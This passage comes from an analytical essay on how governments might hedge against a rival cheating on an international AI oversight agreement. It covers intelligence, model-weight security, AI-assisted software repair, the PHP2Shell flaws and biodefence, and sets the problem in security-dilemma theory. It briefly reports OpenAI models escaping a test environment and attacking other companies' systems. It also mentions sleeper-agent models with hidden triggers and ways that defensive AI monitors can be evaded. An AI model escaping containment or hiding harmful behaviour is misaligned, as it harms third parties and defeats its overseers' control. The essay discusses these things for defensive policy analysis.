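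Bengio proposed Plan B alongside diplomacy, not as a reason to give up on it. In *NAIAC written statement*, Bengio (2023) told advisers to the US government that the first step should be talks with China on shared principles for managing AI risks, while a network of laboratories in several democracies did classified research on countermeasures. By 2024 Bengio was treating adversaries' use of AI and loss of control as separate threats that governments had to tackle together, because a race to beat the adversary would make loss of control more likely.

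### Whether states would cheat

Estimates of how likely cheating is vary widely. Dodge and Hochberg wrote that Beijing "intends to cheat". In their view, American law would force American companies to obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compared this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct under Cold War arms control. They also thought China wanted an agreement because it was behind in advanced models and chips, and would gain by slowing everyone else while it caught up.

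Their evidence about intentions is indirect. It comes mostly from China's record on trade agreements and from what other governments did decades ago, and neither shows how Beijing would behave with inspectors in its data centres. Recent diplomacy also only partly supports the claim that China is eager for AI arms control. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) describes China as long resistant to two-way negotiations in fields where it feels behind, and as suspicious that talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead. China has been keener on multilateral bodies, and in July 2026 it and 28 other countries founded one for AI cooperation.

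Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to refuse an agreement, keep advanced chips and tools away from China, and build as fast as possible. A government that shared their view of China but had already signed would have strong reason to prepare defences. In the worked example, defences save 120 if cheating is certain.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect much less cheating. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, so no leader who understood this would want to build it secretly. They think people who expect cheating wrongly picture a gamble that some rulers might take, with a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction. They still want monitoring and enforcement, by military force if necessary, because some leaders may not understand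 the danger.

Proponents of a ban on superintelligence point out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them on its enemies. But North Korea's leaders understood very well what nuclear weapons do and still built them, because owning them was useful. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit building it, so the comparison supports a ban only if leaders believe that building a superintelligence is as suicidal as starting a nuclear war.

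They may not believe this yet. In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. But the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and may not represent official policy. Trump, asked in September about a slowdown, replied that "whoever wins AI wins".

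The two camps are also partly talking about different technologies. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss superintelligence, while Dodge and Hochberg discuss AI as a source of national power. A model that is only very good at breaking into networks does not kill its owner, so even a government terrified of superintelligence might secretly build one, and its rival would have reason to prepare for it.

### How it looks from Beijing

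Chinese officials and commentators distrust the United States at least as much. When the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that none of them would follow through. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma said (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

In *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (Huxiu, 2026), the commentator Li Yuhua compared the proposed joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history that was a trap for the guest. Li argued that if the slowdown relied on model testing, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, existing American industry standards could become the international rules and limit China's ability to catch up.

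China's official complaints about the United States are mostly about treaties. In 2025, China Daily quoted a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that the United States had "wantonly withdrawn" from international agreements and should answer concerns about its own compliance. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 blames "a certain country" for the decline of the treaty system, and the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* identifies that country as the United States.

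These fears call for different precautions. Dodge and Hochberg worry about secret violations, which inspectors might find. The greater worry in the Chinese sources is that the United States will write the rules to suit itself and leave the agreement when they stop being convenient. Inspectors can't do much about an open withdrawal, so China would have reason to hedge even if it trusted the inspections completely.

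The historical record doesn't settle who is right. When Roberts counted in 2001, the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures since Iklé's article, and many states had largely complied with theirs. But some had signed intending to cheat, and there had been violations in every decade. A government that looked at this record would have trouble defending certainty about whether a rival will cheat.

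### Who has the means

An effective defence against advanced AI needs computing power, good models, skilled staff and an intelligence service that can tell what the rival is doing. The United States leads in nearly all of these. By one estimate in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, China has about a seventh of America's computing power. The gap matters for defence as well as for training, because checking a whole country's software for flaws means running models on an enormous amount of code.

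China is much closer in model quality. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Qi cited, put the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. China is already preparing, even without an agreement. In September its intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons, and promised better technical tools for assessing AI risks and dealing with vulnerabilities.

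Intelligence may be the hardest of the four for a smaller state to acquire. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, using satellites, intercepted signals and other "national technical means". Other members would depend more on the agreement's shared technical body and on what the two powers chose to tell them. Such sharing can work, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has used members' satellite images and documents, for example on Iran's undeclared enrichment of uranium.

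At a Canadian parliamentary committee in December 2025, Conservative MP Michael Barrett asked what would happen if Canada, a middle power, restrained its own AI under a treaty that Russia or China did not join. He wanted to know whether it would have to "watch and hope" or could use AI models to defend itself. According to the House of Commons of Canada transcript, the witnesses, from the AI company Conjecture, answered only part of this. They thought everyone would lose against superintelligence, including the country that built it. Before that point, they saw a real race in which stronger systems bring real benefits, and they saw international agreements as the way out. When another MP asked how to protect critical infrastructure, one witness suggested that countries should seriously consider national firewalls. Canada could afford a firewall, but it would make the internet less open and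 would not stop an attacker who was already inside.

A state like Canada could rely on an ally, which is the cheapest choice but leaves it dependent on someone else's decisions. After using Mythos Preview to find the flaws, Anthropic gave selected defenders privileged access. Dodge and Hochberg wrote that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the company to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and that Anthropic withdrew them from public release. Anthropic has since released newer versions, but an ally that had built its cyber defences around the withdrawn models would have had weaker defences for a time.

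Free models offer some protection against this. Qi quoted JPMorgan's judgement that Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier while remaining free to download. Nobody can withdraw a model that a state already has on its own computers. But attackers can download the same model and look for weaknesses it misses.

Bengio suggested that like-minded countries should share expensive computing and draw on one another's researchers. He named the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a possible group.

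The worked example shows why smaller countries might want to share the cost of defences. Suppose a small state would lose 100 from a violation, a tenth of the original figure, but the defences still cost 5, because finding and fixing a flaw in common software takes as much work for a small country as for a large one. The state would save only 1.2, so building the defences alone would waste money. If ten such states split the bill, each would pay 0.5 and still save 1.2. But they would have to trust one another with a list of their weaknesses, and a state without partners it trusted that much might reasonably accept the risk.

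## What the countermeasures are and how they work

In December 2024 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, published *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a plan for defending against hostile AI. Governments were then learning to check whether companies' AI products were safe to release. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argued that governments also had to prepare for what "the worst people in the world might do" with the most advanced models. The plan gives governments four jobs: working out what a hostile AI could do, developing countermeasures, paying for wider preparedness, and coping with uncertainty about how the technology will develop. It covers AI that escapes human control as well as AI used by an enemy.

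### Building the threat in order to study it

The most contentious proposal is that governments should build dangerous AI themselves, which Zelikow and colleagues called "a fraught, humbling, and morally challenging necessity". Teams from government and the leading companies would deliberately train models capable of terrible harm, find out what they can do, and design defences against them.

Zelikow and colleagues argue that testing commercial products would miss much of the danger. An enemy could train a model on military, police or criminal data that no company has, for purposes no company would consider. Companies have little incentive to explore this, since it probably wouldn't make money, and they lack the classified intelligence to do it well. Zelikow and colleagues compare building such models to vaccine research, in which scientists handle and sometimes develop dangerous pathogens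 inside high-security laboratories. Building the models would also show intelligence services what to look for, because a hostile project would probably need similar data, equipment and specialists.

The models could escape, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke out of a closed test environment and attacked other companies' systems. A rival could steal them. The defenders could also guess wrong and spend years preparing for an AI that nobody builds.

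An oversight agreement would complicate the work further. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty, training a large attack model for study would need an exception from the executive council, so a government might have to ask for its rival's vote. Both sides could legally run smaller projects, but either side's could easily be mistaken for a weapons programme.

Zelikow and colleagues wanted a small group of allies, starting with the United States and Britain, to do the sensitive work. China could join a wider forum on AI safety. They doubted that older arms control was a good model, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement.

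The essay covers preparedness in much less detail. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, provides more and makes 23 recommendations. IFP wrote it in response to the July open letter on pacing, and it covers the risk from AI that automates AI research. Many of its proposals would also protect a country whose treaty partner cheated.

### Finding out what a rival is building

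IFP wants the US intelligence agencies to concentrate on China's AI industry. Their targets would include regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers, chip companies and the laboratories' computer systems. A single organisation would bring together the people who recruit informants, intercept communications and catch foreign spies. Its analysts would search the raw intelligence for signs that a project was becoming dangerous or breaking a commitment.

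The agencies would also track, without asking permission, where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing power and what they use it for. The agencies would use satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, informants and records of where chips go. IFP compares this to how American intelligence tracks nuclear material to support international inspectors.

Barely 50 people worldwide work on technical methods of AI verification, by one optimistic count that IFP cites. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely heavily on this kind of spying.

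Intelligence gives the defender more time against every kind of attack, but it doesn't stop any of them. A satellite can photograph a building site within a week, but recruiting an informant inside a secret laboratory may take years. Small computing clusters and adapted civilian models would still be very hard to find. Giving many analysts access to raw intelligence should help them connect the evidence, but it also lets one disloyal analyst betray much more.

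### Protecting models from theft

A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, needs only enough chips to run it, not the large training cluster that inspectors are looking for. Protecting weights therefore closes a gap in inspection as well as protecting a national lead.

According to IFP, well-resourced state hackers can already steal weights, and AI companies can't currently prevent it. Its plan relies on a five-step security scale developed by RAND, another American research organisation. Levels 4 and 5, which are for defending against the most capable attackers, involve isolated computers, vetted staff, close monitoring and strict limits on who knows what. Zelikow and colleagues cited RAND's view that level 5 does not seem feasible without substantial government help.

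IFP wants the government to build a secure data centre at one of these levels, both to test the guidelines and to hold especially sensitive models. RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale version $277–345 million, which is small compared with the cost of the models it would protect. The bigger drawback may be that researchers will work more slowly if they can't freely copy a model or connect it to the internet.

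Secure storage also can't stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. IFP puts the American lead at around eight months and cites an industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven more. A company that sells access to a model has to show customers the model's answers, so it can make distillation harder but probably can't end it. Computer security doesn't protect data centres from bombs either, and Zelikow and colleagues pointed out that data centres are easy to identify and target.

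### Repairing software before an attacker finds the flaw

AI can search code for security flaws much faster than people can. A defender who searches first can repair a flaw before a rival uses it. This takes capable models, plenty of computing power, and engineers who understand the software well enough to change it safely.

IFP proposes Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort to give AI security tools and free computing to the people who defend critical infrastructure. It would start with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and could extend to the private code that runs power stations and other essential services. A second project, the Great Refactor, would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Translation can remove a whole class of flaws,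 including undiscovered ones that would remain if flaws were repaired one at a time. The aim is to translate the most important code before 2030.

The defender's advantage may not last long. IFP estimates that Chinese and freely downloadable models trail the best American ones by about eight months, and that AI's hacking ability doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, the leading models become about three times as capable at hacking in eight months. A defender with the better model could find flaws before its rival can, but would have to repair them within about eight months.

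An agreement that capped AI development could take away the leading country's head start, which would hurt its defenders. But if attackers' models also stopped improving, defenders would have time to fix the flaws that models of that level can find. The cap could then do more for cyber defence than the lead had done, provided that both sides kept to it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Much of this work remains slow even when AI finds the flaw, as a recent scare showed. PHP is a free programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server.

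In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the problems the auditors had reported, a PHP developer noticed signs of a deeper fault in how the software behaved when it ran out of memory. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody fixed it then because the security team could imagine an attack but had no working example, and more concrete problems needed attention.

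Every possible repair also had drawbacks. Some would have broken existing websites or made servers easier to crash, and others would have required changes to many third-party add-ons. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, so work on a repair stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a nonprofit that funds much of PHP's development, called the delay a structural failure.

AI helped turn the theoretical danger into a real one. On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began a new audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On August 11 a Calif researcher reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the underlying fault the same day. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later sent more reports. The foundation's security staff made the repair their top priority and eventually worked on it around the clock.

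Two groups of defenders found the same flaw on the same day, so a rival with similar tools could probably have found it too. The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups were connected to the same programme and may have used similar models. Still, a government that kept such a flaw secret to use later would be taking a large risk with its own servers.

Calif and the PHP developers kept the details quiet while the repair was under way. The plan was to give the repair to the largest web hosting companies first, so that they could protect most of the internet's servers before attackers could study it. But at about 15:00 UTC on October 20, the official identification numbers of the two flaws began circulating online. The foundation said this was two days before the planned release, while Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security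 Patch*, said it was one day before.

The developers brought the release forward and published the fixes on October 21 at 13:40 UTC, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). That was less than 23 hours after the leak and 71 days after the August reports. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages. Website operators then spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked, as InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) described.

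On October 17, three days before the public leak, Amazon detected an attempt to use the flaws. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, suggested that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that attempts multiplied quickly after the patches came out and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

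The mass break-ins that many people feared did not follow. GreyNoise runs decoy servers to watch for attacks, and its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts by October 28. Only two succeeded, both against the company's own deliberately vulnerable machines. Decoys can't show what happened on other servers, though. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had breached a network tied to the US government, and that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls after PHP2Shell exploits hit targets in four countries. That is one outlet's account, but a few well-chosen targets would be more useful to a spying state than many random websites.

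Whittaker credited the careful sharing of fixes with preventing a worse outcome, but also credited luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. By December the industry was asking whether it had overreacted, a question that *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) examines. The alarm may have helped, because frightened operators install fixes sooner.

On November 19, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October repair was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Both October flaws involved mishandled memory, the sort of error that translating PHP into Rust should largely prevent. But the translators would have to change PHP's core without breaking everything built on it, the same difficulty that held up the 2024 repair.

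Human work limits the speed of repair at every stage. Daubois (2026) explained in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a member of the small team reads every report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict. Between July 1 and mid-October, the team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps to sort the reports, but it also helps outsiders write more of them. A national repair programme that bought a lot of AI but hired few maintainers would mostly add to the backlog of reports waiting for human review.

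### Defences against biological attack

A hostile state could use AI to help design a pathogen or solve problems in making one. How much AI helps is in dispute. IFP notes that the measured benefit to novices was not significant as of mid-2025, but that models have since improved on every biology benchmark. A state with trained biologists might benefit in different ways than a novice would, perhaps by testing more designs in less time.

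IFP thinks the attacker has a large natural advantage, because an attack costs less than the defence and takes less time to prepare. AI can supply the information and practical know-how that attackers mostly lack, but it can't by itself produce the factories, equipment and stocks that defenders lack. So IFP wants the physical work to begin before anyone knows how serious the threat will be.

One defence is to screen orders for DNA. Companies that make DNA would check each customer and compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. This could stop an amateur or a small terrorist group, but it would do much less against a state, which can make DNA in its own laboratories.

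Early detection works no matter who made the pathogen. IFP proposes spending $80 million a year on a warning system that sequences the genetic material in samples from wastewater, travellers and patients. Unlike an ordinary test, which looks for one known germ, sequencing can reveal a germ that nobody expected. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak found 12 days sooner would be a sixteenth of the size. The system would miss an attack in a town that nobody was sampling, and detection only helps if there is a way to respond.

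The quickest countermeasure is handing out respirators, which protect against airborne germs of almost any design. A government can buy and store them years ahead. Vaccines are more specific and can't be made until scientists have identified the pathogen, so IFP wants factories kept ready to switch to a new product. It also wants the government to promise to buy antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and to test ways of cleaning indoor air, including a type of ultraviolet light called far-UVC.

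Stocks expire, idle factories cost money, and governments tend to lose interest between outbreaks. Zelikow and colleagues judged in 2024 that the United States was poorly prepared for biological dangers even after COVID-19.

### Keeping power, money and communications running

Some attacks will succeed, so a government also needs to limit the damage and restore the services people depend on. This takes spare equipment, copies of essential records, staff who know how to work without their usual computers, and regular practice.

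Manual controls helped Ukraine recover from a cyberattack in December 2015 that cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and switched the electricity back on by hand, and most customers had power again within hours. This would be harder on grids that have since removed their manual controls or the staff who knew how to use them. Restarting an entire grid after a total blackout is harder still, because most power stations need some electricity to start.

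Banks can keep copies of account records on storage that has no connection to their networks, so that an intruder who gets into the network can't alter the copies. Emergency services can keep radios and satellite phones in case the mobile network fails. These preparations are fairly cheap and work against attacks from any source, including ordinary criminals. They can fail if nobody tests them. For example, a bank that has never tried to rebuild its accounts from the backup doesn't know how long that would take.

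Physical damage takes longest to repair. Few factories make large transformers, and a utility can wait years for a new one. IFP recommends more domestic production of transformers, high-voltage cable and switching equipment, mainly so that the grid can supply new data centres, but a damaged grid would need the same parts. IFP also cites a US Department of Energy finding that a new transmission line takes about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. A state that wanted a second route for its electricity would have to start work on it long before it had evidence of cheating.

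### AI systems that detect and answer attacks

An attack by AI could move faster than a human security team. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, proposed a "digital immune system" of specialised models that monitor a network, learn its normal behaviour and react to anything unusual. A model trained on normal readings from a power grid could notice strange voltages or unfamiliar code at a substation and isolate the substation before its equipment suffered damage.

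Banks already use simpler systems of this kind to flag suspicious payments within milliseconds, and email providers use them to catch fraudulent messages. IFP proposes also using AI to search continuously for traces of intruders, a job that specialists usually do after a break-in. It also wants internet, cloud, financial and security companies to pool their data so that they can recognise when attacks on thousands of targets are part of one campaign. As of 2026, the systems for doing this across a whole country didn't exist.

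False alarms limit how much anyone can leave to such a system. A monitor that checks ten million events a day on a power company's network and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 would raise 100 false alarms a day. If people check each one, the response slows to human speed. If the system acts by itself, it will sometimes disconnect working equipment, and an attacker could learn to trigger these disconnections.

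An intruder who was already in the network during training might also escape notice, because the model would have learned to treat the intruder's activity as normal. A new system therefore needs to be trained on a network free of intruders, which is hard to guarantee.

Attackers also have reason to target the defending model, because it has access to sensitive data and can control important machinery. Nouri wanted defensive systems to undergo the same hostile testing as other national security equipment. IFP proposes a government office to search American AI for "sleeper agents", models with hidden harmful behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. A country that bought its defences from abroad would have even more reason to check them for such behaviour.

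Smaller organisations may need years to benefit from these countermeasures. A large bank can buy and test a defensive model, but a rural water company may have no security staff. Nouri recommended pre-tested tools and public support for small utilities, schools and local governments, because an attacker can choose the weakest target.

### A reserve from which to restart

If a rival broke the agreement, the victim might want to resume the development it had given up. It would need chips, electricity, data, and people who remembered how to train a large model. Resuming development would fit Iklé's idea of a restorative measure.

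Chips may be the easiest part. By the draft treaty's figures, 100,000 H100s running at full speed would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the proposed limit for a training run. Real training is slower, but it would still take only weeks. A state would do better to use its chips for permitted services, such as medical software, and redirect them in an emergency than to store them unused, since newer chips soon do the same work with much less electricity.

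The United States already has legal powers to direct computing resources to defence. Zelikow and colleagues pointed to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defence needs ahead of other customers'. The government could claim chips, energy and software, even for its exclusive use, and could take over production from companies such as Nvidia. It might also combine the computing power of several companies. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), estimated that the country had more than five million graphics processors devoted to AI.

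Pruet and colleagues left open whether computing power would become a decisive national resource. It might, partly because recent models give better answers when they compute for longer. A state could therefore use reserve chips for defence on the first day, by running its existing models for longer or running more copies of them. It might repair thousands of flaws while its researchers were still preparing a new training run.

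Researchers are harder to keep in reserve. Zelikow and colleagues noted that the best are scarce, come from many countries and attract competing offers. Five years into a ban, many would have moved to other work, and the rest would have no recent experience of training frontier models.

IFP's plan for pacing offers a partial answer. If AI research became too dangerous, companies would move people and computing into safety, defence and new applications, and the government would help them stay commercially viable. This would keep the teams together and their skills fairly fresh. But the state would still start behind the violator. It could also have all the right resources and be too slow to use them, which Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues was like being offered a feast when "your jaw is wired shut".

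### What governments do now

Governments already run early versions of some of these defences. They built them in response to new AI models, ordinary hackers and the last pandemic, not to hedge against an AI treaty failing.

Britain and the United States each set up a public institute to test advanced models after an international summit on AI safety in 2023. By the end of 2024 the two were working together and had begun testing models from three leading companies before release. Zelikow and colleagues thought the British government might be further along in tests with security implications. Britain's institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and America's is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

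Such tests show a government what its own country's companies can build, which is a useful guide to what a rival might build soon. They don't show what the rival has already built. IFP considers CAISI too small even for its present work and recommends at least $84 million a year, with 184 staff. It also wants CAISI to place people inside the leading companies. The tests themselves carry some danger, and IFP notes that the British institute has reported a cybersecurity incident similar to OpenAI's but less serious.

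The US government also has a programme that provides 30 days' early access to new models. IFP mentions it as one way for defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed in an earlier competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, that AI systems could find and repair software flaws automatically.

The newest American body is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its published work so far concerns American companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Because an intelligence chief runs the force, it could fairly easily extend its work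 to foreign AI, but it has announced no programme of defences against a treaty partner that cheats.

### How the defences compare

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a standard security planning formula: risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Protecting models from theft mostly reduces the threat, repairing software reduces vulnerability, and spare transformers for the power grid reduce the consequences. Halving one factor halves the risk, while halving all three cuts it to an eighth. This is a reason to spend on all three, at least while the first improvements are cheap.

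The times below for software repair come from IFP's proposals, and the time for power lines comes from the Department of Energy. The other times are rough estimates.

| Defence | What goes in | Attack it answers | Time needed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on rivals | Informants, intercepts, satellites, chip records | Any, by giving warning | Weeks for images, years for informants | Small clusters and adapted civilian models |
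| Protection from theft | Secure data centres, vetted staff, monitoring | Theft of model weights | A year or more | Insiders, distillation, physical attack |
| Software repair | AI models, computing, expert maintainers | Break-ins through unknown flaws | Three years for Patchlight, until 2030 for rewriting code | Too few maintainers, leaks, users who don't install repairs |
| Biological defence | DNA screening, sequencing, respirators, vaccine factories | Engineered pathogens | Months for respirators, years for factories | States that make their own DNA, expired stocks |
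| Keeping services running | Spare parts, offline records, manual controls, practice | Attacks that get through | Months for backups, about ten years on average for a new power line | Untested plans, long waits for equipment |
| AI detection and response | Specialised models, network data, human reviewers | Fast attacks on networks | Already in use at banks, years for small utilities | False alarms, tampering, intruders already inside |
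| Reserve for a restart | Chips, power, data, researchers | A rival's growing lead after breakout | Weeks for chips, longer for staff | Lost skills, and a late start |

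## How defensive preparation alarms a rival

A security dilemma arises when what one state does to be safer makes another less safe and provokes a response. A government may repair its software, spy on a rival's laboratories and keep chips in reserve only to be safe, but the rival sees a country that is getting better at finding software flaws, has informants in the rival's laboratories and could restart a large training run within weeks.

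The political scientist John Herz named this problem the "security dilemma" in 1950. He argued that because no authority above states guarantees their safety, each state worries about attack and gathers power to protect itself. That power makes its neighbours less secure, so they prepare for the worst and gather power of their own, even if no state wants war.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the best-known account of when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. A householder can put bars on the windows without worrying anyone except burglars, but states can rarely make themselves safer without alarming other states. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any such navy could also raid another country's coast and cut off its trade, whatever Britain intended.

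Jervis also quoted a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a railway, it would gain a defensive advantage, whereas Russia would gain an offensive one if it built alone. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money for no gain, but it would still be much better off than if only Russia had built. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither country would build, which is the outcome an oversight agreement is meant to secure.

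Country A might, for example, keep to the agreement and use a permitted AI model to find flaws in the software that runs its power grid. If country B runs much of the same software, A would then know about flaws in B's grid too. B couldn't tell whether A would repair them or save them for an attack, so it might start a similar project. A, which meant no harm, could then take B's project as a sign that B might be hostile.

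### Jervis's four situations

Two variables determine how serious the dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance, which is how hard successful attack is compared with successful defence, at equal cost. Jervis divided this into two questions. If a rival spends a dollar on forces that could attack, does it take more or less than a dollar to offset them? And once both sides have their forces, is it better to strike first or to wait?

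Software flaws put some pressure on states to strike first. A secret flaw loses almost all its value to an attacker once the software's owner repairs it, so a state saving one for later has a reason to use it early.

The other variable is distinguishability, or how well an outside observer can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Jervis thought an advantage for the defence could only ease the dilemma, but a clear difference between the two kinds of preparation would nearly abolish it. Peaceful states could then recognise one another, and a state planning an attack would reveal its intentions by acquiring offensive equipment.

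Together the two variables produce four situations. The AI defences in the table are examples of what might belong in each.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can't tell defence from offence** | Doubly dangerous. Even peaceful states behave like aggressors. *Examples: building hostile AI to study it, breaking into a rival's networks to watch it, keeping chips for a restart* | The dilemma exists but is milder, and both sides can be fairly safe. *Example: using AI to find flaws in software whose owners repair it quickly* |
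| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but an aggressor could still succeed. Its preparations give some warning. *Examples: stocks of respirators, early detection of outbreaks* | Doubly stable. States can protect themselves without threatening anyone. *Examples: offline bank records, manual controls for power grids, rewriting public code in a safer language* |

Jervis's scheme describes the whole military situation between states, so using it to sort individual defences stretches it a little. Some placements could also change. For example, AI-assisted repair belongs on the right only while repairs reach most computers before attackers do. A chip reserve is on the left because a rival can't tell whether its owner plans to restart development in response to another party's violation or to commit one itself, and because whoever starts first may gain a lasting lead.

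How a state reacts also depends on how much it would lose if it cooperated and its rival cheated. Jervis pointed out that a state that can survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could tolerate a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would make catastrophe almost certain. Governments that disagree about how dangerous a rival's AI lead would be are likely to disagree about how quickly to respond. Backups and spare transformers help because a country that can recover from an attack has less reason to panic over ambiguous evidence, such as an unclear satellite photograph.

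### One model for defence and attack

The same AI model can be both a defensive tool and a weapon. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products, released on November 9, as a single underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work on cyber defence or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

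An earlier pair of models followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes Mythos 5 as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government, released Mythos 5 first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic also warned that without safeguards, Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity could cause serious damage.

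The only differences between the public product and the dangerous one are therefore the safeguards and a list of approved users. Anthropic could change either without training a new model. The Chinese government can inspect neither, and it knows that the US government helped with the release.

Chinese reactions in 2026 closely fit the dilemma. In June, *Mutually assured disruption* (Shen, 2026) reported that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, had called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone, and that he wanted a Chinese equivalent. A security company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but others in China were also worried. According to *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026), by August China was promoting open AI to the world while privately fearing a closed American model that it could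 not use.

Chen Yixin, the Chinese intelligence chief who warned about American models in September, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. The models' abilities were enough to worry him, although he did not allege that anyone had used either one against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

One way to reassure a rival would be to remove the dangerous skills from the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general coding skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, which was lower than the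 90.5% for a similar version without the removals but higher than its predecessor's score.

So a serious attempt to make a model less dangerous lowered its score by about a tenth. This is probably because a model that can write and repair complicated programs already has most of the skills needed to break them. Kimi's weights are also free to download, so anyone with suitable data could train the missing skills back in.

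### Studying a weapon by building it

Zelikow and colleagues wanted governments to train harmful models so that they could design defences against them. A rival that discovered such a project would have found a real weapon, even if the government running it called it research. Companies testing their ordinary models can also find that they have built such a weapon.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had been testing what unreleased models could do. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

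VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gave a more alarming account. The companies believed they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, though they had not yet done so. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, disputed reports that it had requested a pause.

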